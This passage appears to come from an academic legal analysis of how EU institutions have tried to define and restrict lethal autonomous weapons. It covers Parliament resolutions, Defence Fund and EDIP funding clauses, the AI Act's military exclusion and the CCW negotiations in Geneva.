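In 2014 the debate was mostly about existing drones. Dimitrios Kourkoulas, a Greek minister speaking for the EU's foreign policy chief, told members that drones' endurance and versatility made their wider use inevitable (European Parliament, 2014). A large majority voted for the resolution the next day, but the ban on autonomous weapons was only one of its demands.

The Greens had pressed other groups for months to hold the 2018 debate. On the Greens/EFA website, they described autonomous weapons as unmanned weapons whose selection and destruction of a target "are not subject to human control". The final text dropped "unmanned" and added "meaningful". Gahler, Preda and colleagues (2018) had tabled a separate text, *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems*, for the centre-right EPP group a week before the vote. Six groups, from the left to the Eurosceptic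 EFDD, then backed a joint resolution. Compromise between such different parties may explain why the resolution both calls for a ban and gives assurances about missile defence and weapons in service.

Bodil Valero, the Greens' security spokesperson, said the power over life and death should "never be taken out of human hands", according to EU Reporter's *European Parliament to call for a ban on #KillerRobots* (2018). Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, told members that the subject was not science fiction. She wanted to explore AI's possibilities while respecting human rights and international law, and planned to raise the matter with defence ministers, according to *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament*, published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

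Psaledakis (2018) reported that most speakers supported the resolution on grounds of human rights and humanitarian law. Some feared that legislation would hold back AI research, and others saw a security risk if only some countries allowed these weapons. The first objection is weak because the resolution concerned weapons, not civilian research. The second is more serious, since a European ban would not stop Russia. The change of tone by 2026 suggests that members had come to give this risk more weight. The usual answer is that the Parliament wanted an international treaty, but a treaty helps only if the main producers join and comply.

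In 2021 the rapporteur, Gilles Lebreton, a French MEP from the far-right ID group, said that AI must not replace human decisions. The central principle, according to Wahl's *EP Input on AI*, is that AI should remain a tool to assist people in deciding or acting. Some critics thought the position on weapons was too weak, according to B2's *Artificial intelligence*.

Support fell from about 82 per cent of those voting or abstaining in 2018 to about 53 per cent in 2021. The drop is weak evidence that members had changed their minds about autonomous weapons, because they voted on the whole text of the 2021 resolution, which also dealt with courts, facial recognition and state authority.

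### What a resolution can do in law

These resolutions do not bind anyone. The EU makes binding law through regulations, directives and decisions, and to pass these the Parliament usually needs a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Parliament has even less power in foreign and security policy, where the EU treaties rule out legislation and governments normally decide by unanimity. It may question ministers and make recommendations, and the EU's foreign policy chief must consult it on the main choices. In its January 2026 defence report, the Parliament again asked for majority voting in this area, except on military operations.

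The 2018 resolution could therefore not make any weapon illegal, change a member state's rules of engagement or instruct its diplomats in Geneva. It also gave no court grounds to try a soldier for using a weapon that met the definition. The Parliament asked for a common EU position before November 2018, but France and Britain, both member states at the time, opposed negotiations on new law. In 2021 the Parliament was still asking for a strategy. France and five other EU countries put forward a joint proposal with Norway in 2024, using their own description of autonomous weapons.

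A resolution has some procedural effect because the Commission has to explain how it will respond. It did so for the 2021 text on 9 July of that year, according to the procedure file for the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence*, and it answered the drones resolution in *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on drones* (2026). Campaigners can also use the vote to put pressure on governments. In *Heed the European Parliament's Call*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots urged member states to start negotiating a treaty without delay.

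The Parliament has more influence where it shares the power to legislate and approve spending. In 2018 it restated its position on which defence projects the EU should finance and said it was willing to take a similar position in later programmes, according to Parltrack, a website that tracks the Parliament's files. Although the Parliament cannot ban a weapon, it can refuse to fund its development if the governments agree to write that refusal into the funding rules.

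## Binding EU rules on autonomous weapons

No EU law regulates how armed forces use weapons. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and the treaties rule out legislation in foreign and defence policy. But the EU can legislate on industry, research and the internal market, and it has used those powers to subsidise arms. For example, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1525 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) supported ammunition production under treaty articles on the internal market and industry. The EU can attach conditions to the money it provides through such laws. In 2021 the European Parliament used such conditions to get part of its definition of autonomous weapons into binding law.

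### The Defence Fund clause

*Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) set up the European Defence Fund, which has about €9.5 billion for 2021 to 2027. The fund mostly pays groups of companies and research bodies from several countries to develop defence technology together. Article 10(6) bars it from supporting products that international law prohibits. It also bars support for developing lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage targets. This second ban applies only to weapons that carry out "strikes against humans".

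*The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024) calls the regulation the first binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons, and traces how the clause changed during the legislative process. Turek is a lawyer at the European Parliament but wrote the paper in a personal capacity for Article 36. That group coined the term "meaningful human control" and has an interest in the term's success.

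| Stage | Wording on human control | Consequence for funding |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2018 | Lethal strikes "without any human control over the engagement decisions" | Eligibility would follow developments in international law |
| Parliament's amendment | No "meaningful human control" over selecting and attacking "individual targets" | No funding |
| Final regulation, 2021 | No "possibility" of meaningful human control in strikes against humans | No funding, with an exception for defensive systems |

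The Commission's proposal mentioned autonomous weapons only in a recital, so it contained no separate ban on funding them. The Parliament added the ban, using its own 2018 definition. The Parliament and the Council kept the ban in the final text but narrowed it, and all 27 governments voted in favour.

Each condition in the final clause affects which projects can receive money.

Article 2 of the regulation defines 24 terms, but not "lethal autonomous weapons". It defines "control" as decisive influence over a company, because the regulation also limits foreign ownership. Officials therefore have to look elsewhere for the meaning of human control over a weapon.

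The phrase "actions for the development" in Article 10 probably covers research projects as well as development projects, because the article belongs to a part of the regulation that applies to both. A company could still argue that research into autonomous targeting is not covered, because the regulation distinguishes between the two types of project.

The phrase **"without the possibility"** points to a weapon's design, whereas the Parliament's 2018 definition left unclear whether control had to be missing from the design or only from the weapon's use. The drone with two modes can receive money if an informed operator can choose each target in one of them, even if an army later uses only the other. A design test makes sense for a development fund because officials must decide before anyone has used the weapon. But a manufacturer may be able to pass the test by adding an approval mode that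 nobody expects to use in combat.

The final text uses the phrase "selection and engagement decisions" and omits the Parliament's reference to individual targets. A commander who chooses a column of vehicles might therefore have enough control over selection, even if the weapon determines which vehicles it hits.

The condition "strikes against humans" narrows the clause most, but its meaning is uncertain. If it refers to what a weapon aims at, a drone that targets only vehicles remains eligible, even if people are inside them. If it refers to the people a strike kills, the drone may be excluded. Turek connects the clause with the debate about weapons whose target profiles represent people, which supports the first reading. The ICRC's proposed ban on such weapons is clearer because it refers explicitly to target profiles.

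The clause still allows the fund to support "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes". A gun that shoots down missiles hardly needs this exception, because it does not strike humans. The exception matters more for a system that could strike humans, such as an automatic gun guarding a base. Its manufacturer could call it a defensive countermeasure, and the regulation does not define that term either. The legislators could have avoided this ambiguity by limiting the exception to systems that attack uncrewed objects.

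The legislators added a clause on autonomous weapons to a general exclusion of prohibited products, and Turek argues that they must therefore have found existing international law insufficient. That is plausible, although legislators also repeat existing rules for political reassurance. The general exclusion may become more important if states agree on a treaty, because the recital reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476* makes eligibility subject to developments in international law. The fund could then not support a weapon that the treaty prohibited, even if the Article 10 clause allowed it.

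A government can still develop an excluded weapon with its own money. For prototypes in development projects, the fund normally pays up to 20 per cent of eligible costs, and bonuses can raise this to a maximum of 55 per cent. Losing that share could stop a project that no single country can afford, but a large state could probably replace the money. The EU also does not own the products of the development projects it funds, and the regulation leaves arms export decisions to member states.

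### How the Commission screens projects

Under Article 7, the Commission examines the ethics of a project before signing a funding agreement. Applicants first assess their own proposal. The Commission and independent experts then screen it for serious ethical issues and, where appropriate, assess it more fully. They can set conditions in the funding agreement, and they must reject a proposal that is not ethically acceptable.

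According to Turek, the Commission's 2021 guidelines require applicants for EU funding to state which functions of a weapon will be automated or autonomous, and whether AI could make it indiscriminate. The guidelines also cover software that supports human decisions. Applicants must explain how people will keep "meaningful control" over the main parts of each decision, even for a system that only recommends targets, which most definitions of autonomous weapons leave out.

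Under the guidelines, AI systems should also be explainable and traceable. The expert group in Geneva removed both qualities from its 2026 report, so the EU's written standards for its applicants go further than those the CCW parties could agree on for themselves.

ENAAT (2025), a European network of groups opposed to the arms trade, calls the applicants' self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise". It notes that members of the European Parliament and the European Ombudsman have complained about a lack of transparency. It also finds it suspicious that the Commission excluded no companies from the 2021 funding round under the EU's general financial rules. The last point is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because those rules are separate from the Article 10 clause and perhaps no applicant broke them. The concern about self-assessment is stronger, because a company that wants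 a grant has a reason to overstate its operator's role, and an expert who sees only the proposal cannot see how the operator would behave under pressure.

Turek suggests that fund officials should explain in international talks how they apply the test of meaningful human control. Their decisions could be more useful to treaty drafters than another abstract definition, particularly if the officials published anonymised examples of projects they had rejected or changed. Some details would have to remain secret, but the regulation already requires the Commission to make the ethics procedures as transparent as possible.

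### What happened to the clause in later programmes

The EU has created several more defence programmes since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The 2023 ammunition programme expired in June 2025. The table compares the Defence Fund with three others.

| Programme | What it supports | Rule on autonomous weapons | Exception for countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Defence Fund, 2021 | Research and development | No money without the possibility of meaningful human control over strikes against humans | Yes |
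| EDIRPA, 2023 | Joint purchases by member states | Same test | No |
| SAFE, 2025 | Loans for defence purchases and investment | No specific rule | Not needed |
| EDIP, 2025 | Joint purchases and industrial production | No money for lethal systems outside a responsible human chain of command, or unable to comply with humanitarian law | No |

EDIRPA was a €300 million EU programme for joint procurement that ran until the end of 2025. Article 8 of its regulation applied the Defence Fund's test to buying weapons but left out the exception for countermeasures, which made it slightly stricter. Governments could still use the money for ordinary missile defence, which does not involve strikes against humans.

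The SAFE programme has no such clause. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1106* (2025) lets member states borrow up to €150 billion, about sixteen times the Defence Fund's budget, to spend on drones, military AI and other things. Its only mention of international bans on certain weapons is in a recital that leaves those bans unaffected. A government could therefore use a SAFE loan to buy an autonomous weapon that the Defence Fund could not have helped develop, as long as international law allowed it.

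One possible justification is that governments must repay the loans, so they are ultimately spending their own money. But the Council set detailed conditions on other matters, such as a rule that no more than 35 per cent of the cost of a product's components may come from outside the EU and a few partner countries. It could also have added a condition on human control. The Parliament could not insist on one because the Council adopted the regulation under an emergency provision of the EU treaties that gives the Parliament no vote.

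The Parliament did have a vote on the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), and it accepted a change to its own standard. In Article 10 of the final text, the Council of the European Union and the Parliament excluded "lethal autonomous systems that operate outside a responsible chain of human command and control" and those that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. The European Parliament (2025) approved this text on 25 November 2025. The exclusion does not include the phrase "meaningful human control".

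The new rule is broader in one respect, because it no longer depends on strikes against humans. A system that kills people while attacking vehicles can fall under it. But a responsible chain of command is a much easier condition to meet than meaningful control over each decision. Suppose a commander orders a munition to search several towns for six hours and attack any person carrying a rifle. No one can recall it, and no operator approves its attacks. The Defence Fund should refuse to fund the development of such a munition if its design allows no more human control than this. Under EDIP, the munition's owner could argue that the commander's order keeps it within the chain of command.

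The rule on humanitarian law would not necessarily exclude the munition either. It covers only systems that *cannot* be used lawfully, and an army might be able to use this one lawfully against soldiers on an isolated battlefield. On balance, the new wording is weaker on weapons that target people. It resembles one of the grounds for a ban in the 2024 French proposal.

The Defence Fund's clause on autonomous weapons still applies alongside EDIP's. The EU amended the Defence Fund regulation in December 2025, partly to let Ukraine take part, but left that clause unchanged. EU rules therefore set a stricter standard for developing weapons that strike people than for producing or buying them.

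The Defence Fund ends in December 2027. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would repeal the Defence Fund regulation and create a European Competitiveness Fund with its own programme for defence research. Governments agreed on part of their negotiating position in June 2026, in the Council of the European Union's *Regulation establishing European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026). After the repeal, meaningful human control will remain a condition for new defence research funding only if legislators include it in the new law. They could also copy the EDIP wording, which governments and the Parliament have accepted more recently.

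### The AI Act's military exclusion

The AI Act of 2024, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, does not apply to autonomous weapons. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to private companies as well as armed forces.

Recital 24 of the AI Act gives two reasons for excluding military AI: national security is the responsibility of the member states, and public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The second reason would be more convincing if international law had specific rules on such AI. For now, there is only the general law of armed conflict and a non-binding Geneva report.

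The word "exclusively" matters for dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. Suppose a company sells image-recognition software to police forces and to an army. The software falls under the Act because it also has a civilian purpose, so the company must meet whatever duties apply. The army may still use it for defence without following the Act. If a company develops software only for the army and the police later borrow it, even temporarily, their use falls under the Act and they must make sure it complies.

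These rules prevent a company from avoiding the Act by finding one military customer. They bring civilian standards into military use only indirectly. An army that buys a commercial product may benefit from the documentation and testing the civilian rules required, but it can also modify the software and remove the safeguards.

At a side event during the expert group's final session, listed by UNODA (2026), organisers compared the AI Act with South Korea's AI law to see how states could put human judgement and control into practice. Article 14, on human oversight, is the obvious place to look. It applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in policing and border control. Providers must design them so that people can:

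- understand what the system can and cannot do
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its results correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its results
- stop it safely.

Much of this would improve a weapon too. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, for instance, needed a better understanding of their system's errors. But oversight under Article 14 is meant to reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that a system creates while serving some other purpose. A weapon's purpose is to destroy or kill, so a rule about it must also settle who decides on the attack and whether the target is lawful. Article 14 also generally lets a system act first and a person correct it afterwards, which can work for a wrongly refused loan but not for a strike, because a strike can't be reversed. A stop button is of limited use once a munition has begun its final dive.

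When software identifies a person remotely from biometric data, such as a face, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control where it would be disproportionate. An army that used the same software to find people to attack would have no such duty under the Act. Humanitarian law would still require it to verify its targets, but does not specify how many people must check or what they must look at. Requiring two separate checks would be a practical addition to military rules on target-recommendation software, if both people see the underlying evidence and not just the software's result.

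The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, made a similar exclusion in its 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence because the organisation's 1949 founding statute keeps them out of its work. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. As a result, neither of Europe's two main legal texts on AI regulates a weapon that armed forces use only for defence.

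### The two-tier approach and EU governments in Geneva

Member states can still agree on rules for weapons by treaty. At the CCW, the EU makes joint statements on their behalf, and they also make national statements. The EU has long held that people must make decisions about lethal force, keep control over the weapons they use and remain accountable. It also supports the two-tier approach, under which states would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest.

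A ship's defensive gun, for example, could remain legal, subject to testing and supervision requirements. Turek sees the same structure in the Defence Fund, which excludes some projects and requires the others to comply with the law and ethical principles. The comparison is useful but limited, because a company that fails the fund's test loses a subsidy but does not break a ban.

States that support a two-tier approach can still disagree about what belongs in each tier. In September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, France and Spain told the preparatory meeting for the review conference that the expert group's report followed this approach. Cuba complained that the report did not adequately reflect it. Brazil said the group had weakened the prohibitions and failed to recognise a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The ICRC also regretted the loss of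 a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it said had received broad support. The report does contain both prohibitions and regulations, as France and Spain claimed, but Brazil and the ICRC have good reason to think its prohibitions add little.

EU governments differed more over the next step than over the structure. Austria and Ireland wanted a mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Ireland said that merely renewing the expert group's old mandate was no longer appropriate. Ireland and Norway had also helped Brazil coordinate a statement on behalf of 47 states that called for negotiations. France was open to a negotiating mandate but would accept a different one if everybody could support it. Germany wanted work on a "meaningful instrument", Italy wanted progress towards effective governance, and Spain wanted the best possible mandate, but none of the three explicitly demanded a mandate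 to negotiate.

Belgium, France and Germany, together with Singapore, had also circulated a paper on possible ways forward. One option was to continue the group's existing mandate, which Brazil rejected as unacceptable. A list of options can help states reach consensus, but this one also kept open a choice that Ireland, another EU member, had ruled out.

The governments also had different concerns about the report's content. Ireland regretted that it no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, traceability or the legal review of modified weapons. For France, experts still had to work on reviews of modified weapons and limits on how far a weapon may change its own mission. Italy welcomed the idea that people can exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". The Parliament's definition refers to individual targets, which makes it harder to reconcile with indirect control.

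None of these six governments used the phrase "meaningful human control" in its statement to that session. Turek points out that some member states that accepted the phrase in the Defence Fund regulation have opposed it in international talks. Some have also argued against special rules for weapons that target people, although the clause they voted for is about strikes against people.

This is less contradictory than it looks, because a vague standard is easier to accept as a condition for a grant than as a prohibition. Officials can discuss a doubtful project with the applicant and change it before any money is paid. Under a treaty, a government could be accused of breaking international law because of a weapon it had already bought. But the clause weakens any claim that the phrase is unusable in law, since EU officials have had to apply it since 2021. Governments that consider the phrase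 too vague for a treaty could use that experience to propose something more exact.

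## Which weapons each definition leaves out

Some definitions leave out weapons that nobody can control if those weapons are too simple, do not learn, or attack only objects. Definitions based on whether people can control a weapon leave out weapons that people could control but don't. The European Parliament's 2018 wording covers most uncontrollable weapons, but it is ambiguous about whether it also covers controllable weapons that an army uses without control, and the Parliament never resolved this ambiguity.

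The table applies six definitions to the seven test cases. "In" means the definition covers the weapon, not that anyone would ban it. "Unclear" means reasonable readings of the wording give different results. The column for China requires a weapon to have all five features in China's definition, as its 2022 paper does.

| Test case | US and ICRC wording | Paragraph 25 (2026) | China's 2018 list | Older UK test | European Parliament (2018) | Defence Fund clause (2021) |
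|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx naval gun | In | In | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Harpy | In | In | Out | Out | Unclear | Out |
| Anti-personnel mine | Unclear | Unclear | Out | Out | Unclear | Unclear |
| Drone locked onto one target | Out | Out | Out | Out | Unclear | Out |
| Drone with two modes | In | In | Out | Out | Unclear | Out |
| Vehicle-hunting swarm | In | In | Out | Out | In | Unclear |
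| Decision-support system | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |

### The contested entries

Mines are the hardest weapons to classify. The American directive excludes them, while the ICRC's wording and paragraph 25 cover a mine only if exploding under whoever steps on it counts as selecting a target. A government could also argue that mines fall outside the Geneva talks, which concern "emerging" technologies. China told the expert group on 31 August 2026 that these should not include long-established weapons that international law already regulates, according to the United Nations transcript. The Parliament's wording arguably covers a mine, since the soldier who lays it does not control who sets it off, but the same resolution excludes "automated" systems. It is also unclear whether the Defence Fund clause covers mines, because it does not define "lethal autonomous weapons".

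A simple mine arguably has four of the five features in China's definition: it is lethal, operates on its own, cannot be called off, and kills regardless of who is there. The definition excludes it only because it lacks the fifth feature, the ability to learn.

Whether the Parliament's wording covers the Harpy depends on the mission. A short search over empty desert is probably under meaningful human control, but a long one over several towns is not. The Defence Fund clause leaves the Harpy out for two separate reasons. The Harpy aims at radars, and its crew could send it on a short search, so meaningful control is possible even if they never do so.

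The Parliament's wording covers the swarm because each drone selects its own target vehicles by shape and heat, which do not distinguish an army truck from a farmer's truck. Under the Defence Fund clause, coverage depends on whether an attack on an occupied vehicle counts as a strike "against humans".

The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* treats the capacity to select targets without human intervention as the central feature of an autonomous weapon. This capacity distinguishes such weapons from software that informs human decisions and from weapons that attack a target somebody has already chosen. The distinction explains why every column excludes decision-support systems and most exclude the drone locked onto one target. According to the United Nations transcript, Australia said in Geneva that it did not read paragraph 25 as aiming to cover decision-support systems, even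 ones that supply information to an autonomous weapon.

The answer in the Parliament's column is less certain for the locked drone, because the definition does not specify whether a weapon qualifies if humans lose control only over the attack.

### Weapons that nobody can control

Weapons resembling the hypothetical swarm have already killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, killing at least two soldiers. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI identified the targets and that the people who launched the drones expected everything in the selected area to die. China's list would leave out such drones unless they also learned in unexpected ways, and the older British test would leave them out unless they understood their commander's purpose.

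The argument that a narrow definition can miss an uncontrollable weapon has four premises:

1. Nobody may be able to control a weapon after launch, even if it is simple, its software never changes and it attacks only objects.
2. Such a weapon can endanger civilians as much as a more sophisticated one.
3. Some definitions still require intelligence, learning or human targets.
4. New rules will apply only to weapons that the definition covers.

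If all four are true, a state could join a treaty on autonomous weapons and release an uncontrollable weapon without breaking any of the treaty's new rules.

Choosing where to release the swarm is not enough control when the target area is a town, because that choice does not determine whether a drone hits an army truck or a delivery van. A critic could argue that the army still controls the swarm by choosing the area, and Horowitz and Scharre accept that kind of control for a fire-and-forget missile. It might be enough over a desert that contains only enemy vehicles.

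Supporters of a high threshold are more likely to argue that simple weapons are less dangerous. Learning does make a weapon harder to predict, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes many AI-enabled weapons as black boxes that respond to countless features of their surroundings. But a weapon that doesn't learn can still be dangerous. For example, a drone that consistently mistakes school buses for troop carriers will keep attacking them.

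Even a well-meant condition can exclude weapons. On 31 August, South Africa proposed that paragraph 25 cover only weapons that can "positively identify" a target, hoping to make accountability clearer. Norway agreed that autonomous weapons should identify targets reliably, but wanted the rules to require it. According to the United Nations transcript, Norway argued that a weapon's inability to do so was all the more reason to cover it. A year earlier, the ICRC had worried that the word "identify" might exclude many autonomous weapons, according to Varella's *Make It or Break It* (2025).

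Conditions about the target can leave out weapons designed to destroy equipment. China wanted paragraph 25 to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", because it was worried about including equipment such as a device for lighting up a battlefield, which might kill someone by accident. But China's wording would also have left out the Harpy, designed to destroy radars, and the swarm, designed to destroy vehicles. Norway pointed out that most weapons are not designed specifically to kill people, but produce a physical effect that armed forces can use for several purposes.

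Some definitions require these features, as their wording shows. Whether the weapons these definitions leave out need new rules depends on how much existing law already regulates them.

This gap is much smaller in the Parliament's 2018 wording than in the British, Chinese or Defence Fund wording. The Parliament's wording requires no particular intelligence, does not mention learning and does not depend on whether the target is a person.

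### Weapons that people could control but don't

The drone with two modes shows the difference between "without control" and "without the possibility of control". Suppose an army trains its operators in approval mode, then switches all its drones to automatic mode during a war and leaves them unsupervised.

Three kinds of wording lead to different results:

- **"Without the possibility of control"** covers a weapon only if *no* way of using it would be under meaningful control. The drone is out, even while it attacks on its own.
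- **"Without control"**, applied to how an army uses the weapon, covers it if nobody has meaningful control in *this* use. The drone is in once the army leaves it in automatic mode unsupervised.
- **A capability test**, as in paragraph 25, covers a weapon if *at least one* way of using it involves no human intervention. The drone is in from the day the army buys it.

The second wording covers every weapon the first does, because a weapon that humans cannot control is always used without human control. It also covers weapons that humans could control but that are sometimes used without that control.

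A second gap arguably arises because the drone has both an approval mode and an automatic mode. The approval mode makes human control possible, and switching to automatic does not change the drone's design, so a definition based on whether control is possible leaves the drone out in both modes. If a treaty's rules on training, search time and supervision apply only to weapons within the definition, the army can use automatic mode without following them.

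The claim that an approval mode makes control possible is the weakest step in the argument. If jamming always cuts the radio link at the front, the mode may be unusable there. A court or a reviewer could decide that control must be possible in the conditions where the army expects to fight. That reading would bring some drones under the definition, but it would still leave out a drone with a working link, however its owners used it.

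This gap does limited harm in the Defence Fund because the clause only determines which projects receive money. In a treaty, the same wording would free an army from duties in wartime.

If the legal test is how a weapon is used, the two-mode drone's status could change during a flight, because the drone can move between the levels of human control listed by Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019). A duty to train operators would also come too late if it began only once they had lost control.

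The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) gave the example of a missile that can find and attack enemy tanks, and suggested that delegates consider whether their concerns were about the type of weapon or about how armed forces use it. For the two-mode drone, the concern has to be about both, because engineers must build in a way to control it and commanders must use that control.

Some states wanted paragraph 25 to include the words "designed to", and there was precedent in the similar language of other weapons treaties. But the expert group's chair replied that armies often use weapons for purposes their designers did not intend. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair gave the example of the German 88-millimetre gun, which was built to shoot down aircraft but proved highly effective against tanks. India preferred "designed to" but acknowledged that "primarily designed to",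 in the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, had led to disputes.

The Parliament's wording closes the second gap only if "without" refers to how the weapon is used. If it refers to how the weapon is designed, the definition excludes the drone. The resolution contains evidence for both readings. Paragraph 25 handles this case better because it covers the drone without requiring proof of how an operator behaved.

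### Whether existing law fills the gaps

France told the expert group that humanitarian law still applies to weapons outside paragraph 25, so leaving them out does not create a legal void, according to the United Nations transcript. This is the usual reply to concerns about gaps. Russia and the United States go further and argue that existing law is sufficient, Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March.

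Existing law already prohibits some of the weapons that narrow definitions miss. SIPRI (2023) notes that, on a common reading of the ban on indiscriminate attacks, armed forces may not use an autonomous weapon they cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. An officer who released the vehicle-hunting swarm over a busy town would probably break this rule, even if the swarm fell outside a treaty's definition of an autonomous weapon.

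The duty to verify targets supports the same conclusion. Sari divides it into gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging whether the target is lawful, and establishing which person or object is the target. The officer can do much of this before launch, but cannot know which vehicles the drones will find. The drones would have to complete the verification by comparing shapes and heat, which is not enough to tell whether a truck is carrying soldiers or vegetables.

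But the law is less definite than these examples suggest. SIPRI found disagreement over how specific a "specific military objective" must be when a weapon relies on a target profile. Some argue that a whole class of targets can qualify. On that view, an officer might lawfully direct the swarm at "enemy vehicles", but would still have to take precautions and avoid excessive harm.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues more broadly that international law governs human decisions and does not fit killings in which software chose the target. According to the Asser Institute's summary (2026), the essay focuses on who answers for an attack when human control is missing, and finds that current proposals leave this question unresolved. The point about enforcement is persuasive, because if a drone kills civilians in circumstances its commander did not foresee, prosecutors may struggle to prove that anyone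 intended the attack or knew it would happen. But somebody still decided to launch the drone, and the state that used it remains responsible for complying with the law.

France is therefore right that leaving a weapon out of a narrow definition does not make it lawful. But any additional duties, such as a maximum search time or a requirement to test the weapon in realistic conditions, do not apply to it. Those duties matter most before an attack, when existing law gives a commander general standards but few exact limits.

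### Whether wide definitions sweep in accepted defences

Czechia warned in Geneva that a broad description could automatically include defensive systems that have only seconds to respond, such as air and missile defences and the active protection systems that shoot down rockets and missiles before they hit a vehicle. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) gives a newer example, Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026. It detects and tracks aerial threats such as drones, and automatically aims firearms at them. If a marine must approve each shot, Bullfrog would count as semi-autonomous under the American directive, but a later software update could remove that step.

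Norway accepted that paragraph 25 might include guns that protect ships at close range, and did not consider this a problem. According to the United Nations transcript, Norway thought such guns raise no particular concern about human judgement and control, so the rules would require little of their owners.

That is convincing for a ship's gun. Its crew can switch it off, it stays with the ship, and it usually fires at missiles far from civilians. The gun could meet limits on area and target type and still serve its purpose. The navy would still have to test the gun and train its crew, but competent navies already do both.

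It is less clear whether a definition should include active protection systems on vehicles. One reason to include them is that they may have to destroy a rocket in a street with civilians nearby, so an army should have to consider where it may switch them on. But requiring a person to approve every shot would make these systems useless, so the rules would have to treat them differently from munitions that search for targets.

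The political objection is harder to answer. Ukraine reminded the expert group that an instrument will be effective only if states are ready to accept it. Governments may not trust later negotiators to keep the rules for missile defence light, and EJIL: Talk! points out that paragraph 25 is so broad that it might even cover some networked sensors. An exclusion for systems that attack only incoming, uncrewed objects would address much of this concern. It should depend on what the system can attack, whereas the Parliament's exclusion depends on what the system is designed to defend against.

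### When missing control is part of the definition

The Parliament's wording defines an autonomous weapon as one without meaningful human control. If a treaty used this definition and also required armed forces to keep autonomous weapons under meaningful human control, no weapon could meet both the definition and the requirement. Once an army restored control over a weapon, the rule would stop applying to it. Neither better supervision nor a clearer meaning of "meaningful" would solve this problem.

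The circularity does not matter if the treaty contains only a ban. "Do not use weapons without meaningful human control" is a coherent rule, and a commander can obey it by restoring control. The Defence Fund clause is also coherent because it only identifies projects that may not receive money. The wording of the Parliament's 2018 resolution suited its purpose because the Parliament wanted a prohibition.

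Under the two-tier approach, a definition that covers only weapons already outside human control would leave the second tier with no weapons to regulate. That tier sets the conditions that keep a weapon under control, such as training and limits on search time, and they need to apply while people still have control.

According to the United Nations transcript, the chair in Geneva told delegates that "this characterization is not about human control" and that later paragraphs of the text dealt with control. Lundgren and Wood argue that a definition should not settle the debate it serves, which also supports keeping the definition separate from the question of human control.

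Changing the Parliament's wording to "weapons that *can* select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control" would keep a well-supervised drone within the definition, so a rule requiring supervision could apply to it. But the definition would then depend on what a weapon can do, and a careless enough operator can use almost any weapon without meaningful control. Drafters would still need a separate condition about what the machine does by itself.

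### A wide scope with narrower bans

The more promising remedy is to define autonomous weapons broadly by what they can do and put the requirement of control in the rules. Chile told the expert group that including a weapon in the definition does not mean banning it. According to the United Nations transcript, Sri Lanka called paragraph 25 a neutral description of autonomous weapons, whatever they target, and wanted a later paragraph to ban those that target people.

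In its position paper on autonomous weapons and humanitarian law, the ICRC (2026) proposes a new treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons, including by limiting their targets and the duration, scale and area of their use. The ICRC cites the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration on exploding bullets and the protocol on blinding lasers as precedents for acting before a weapon causes widespread suffering.

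This structure would close most of both gaps in the test cases. The Phalanx would stay legal under lenient conditions. The Harpy could hunt for radars, but not for six hours over several towns. Rules on training and supervision would apply to the two-mode drone in either mode, so an army could not avoid them by citing the approval mode.

The swarm is the harder case because a ban on targeting people would not cover it. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) supported such a ban but said it would not be enough by itself. The ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons might not apply either, if engineers know exactly how the drones recognise a vehicle. A ban on uses whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit would cover the swarm, and the expert group's July 2026 draft contained one. The ICRC was still asking for another rule that would cover it, under which autonomous weapons could attack only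 objects that are military by nature.

The Holy See proposed a much stricter ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose use "can be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life". This would cover the swarm over a town, but it would also go well beyond existing law, which permits incidental harm that is not excessive. It could forbid an autonomous attack on a warship because one civilian technician was on board. A state that considers killing by machine wrong in itself may welcome that result, but few armed forces would accept it.

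A broad definition would cover the right weapons but change little if the bans that followed it merely repeated existing law. After the November review conference avoided committing to binding rules, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post of 3 December, renewed the call for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Such a ban would go beyond existing law.

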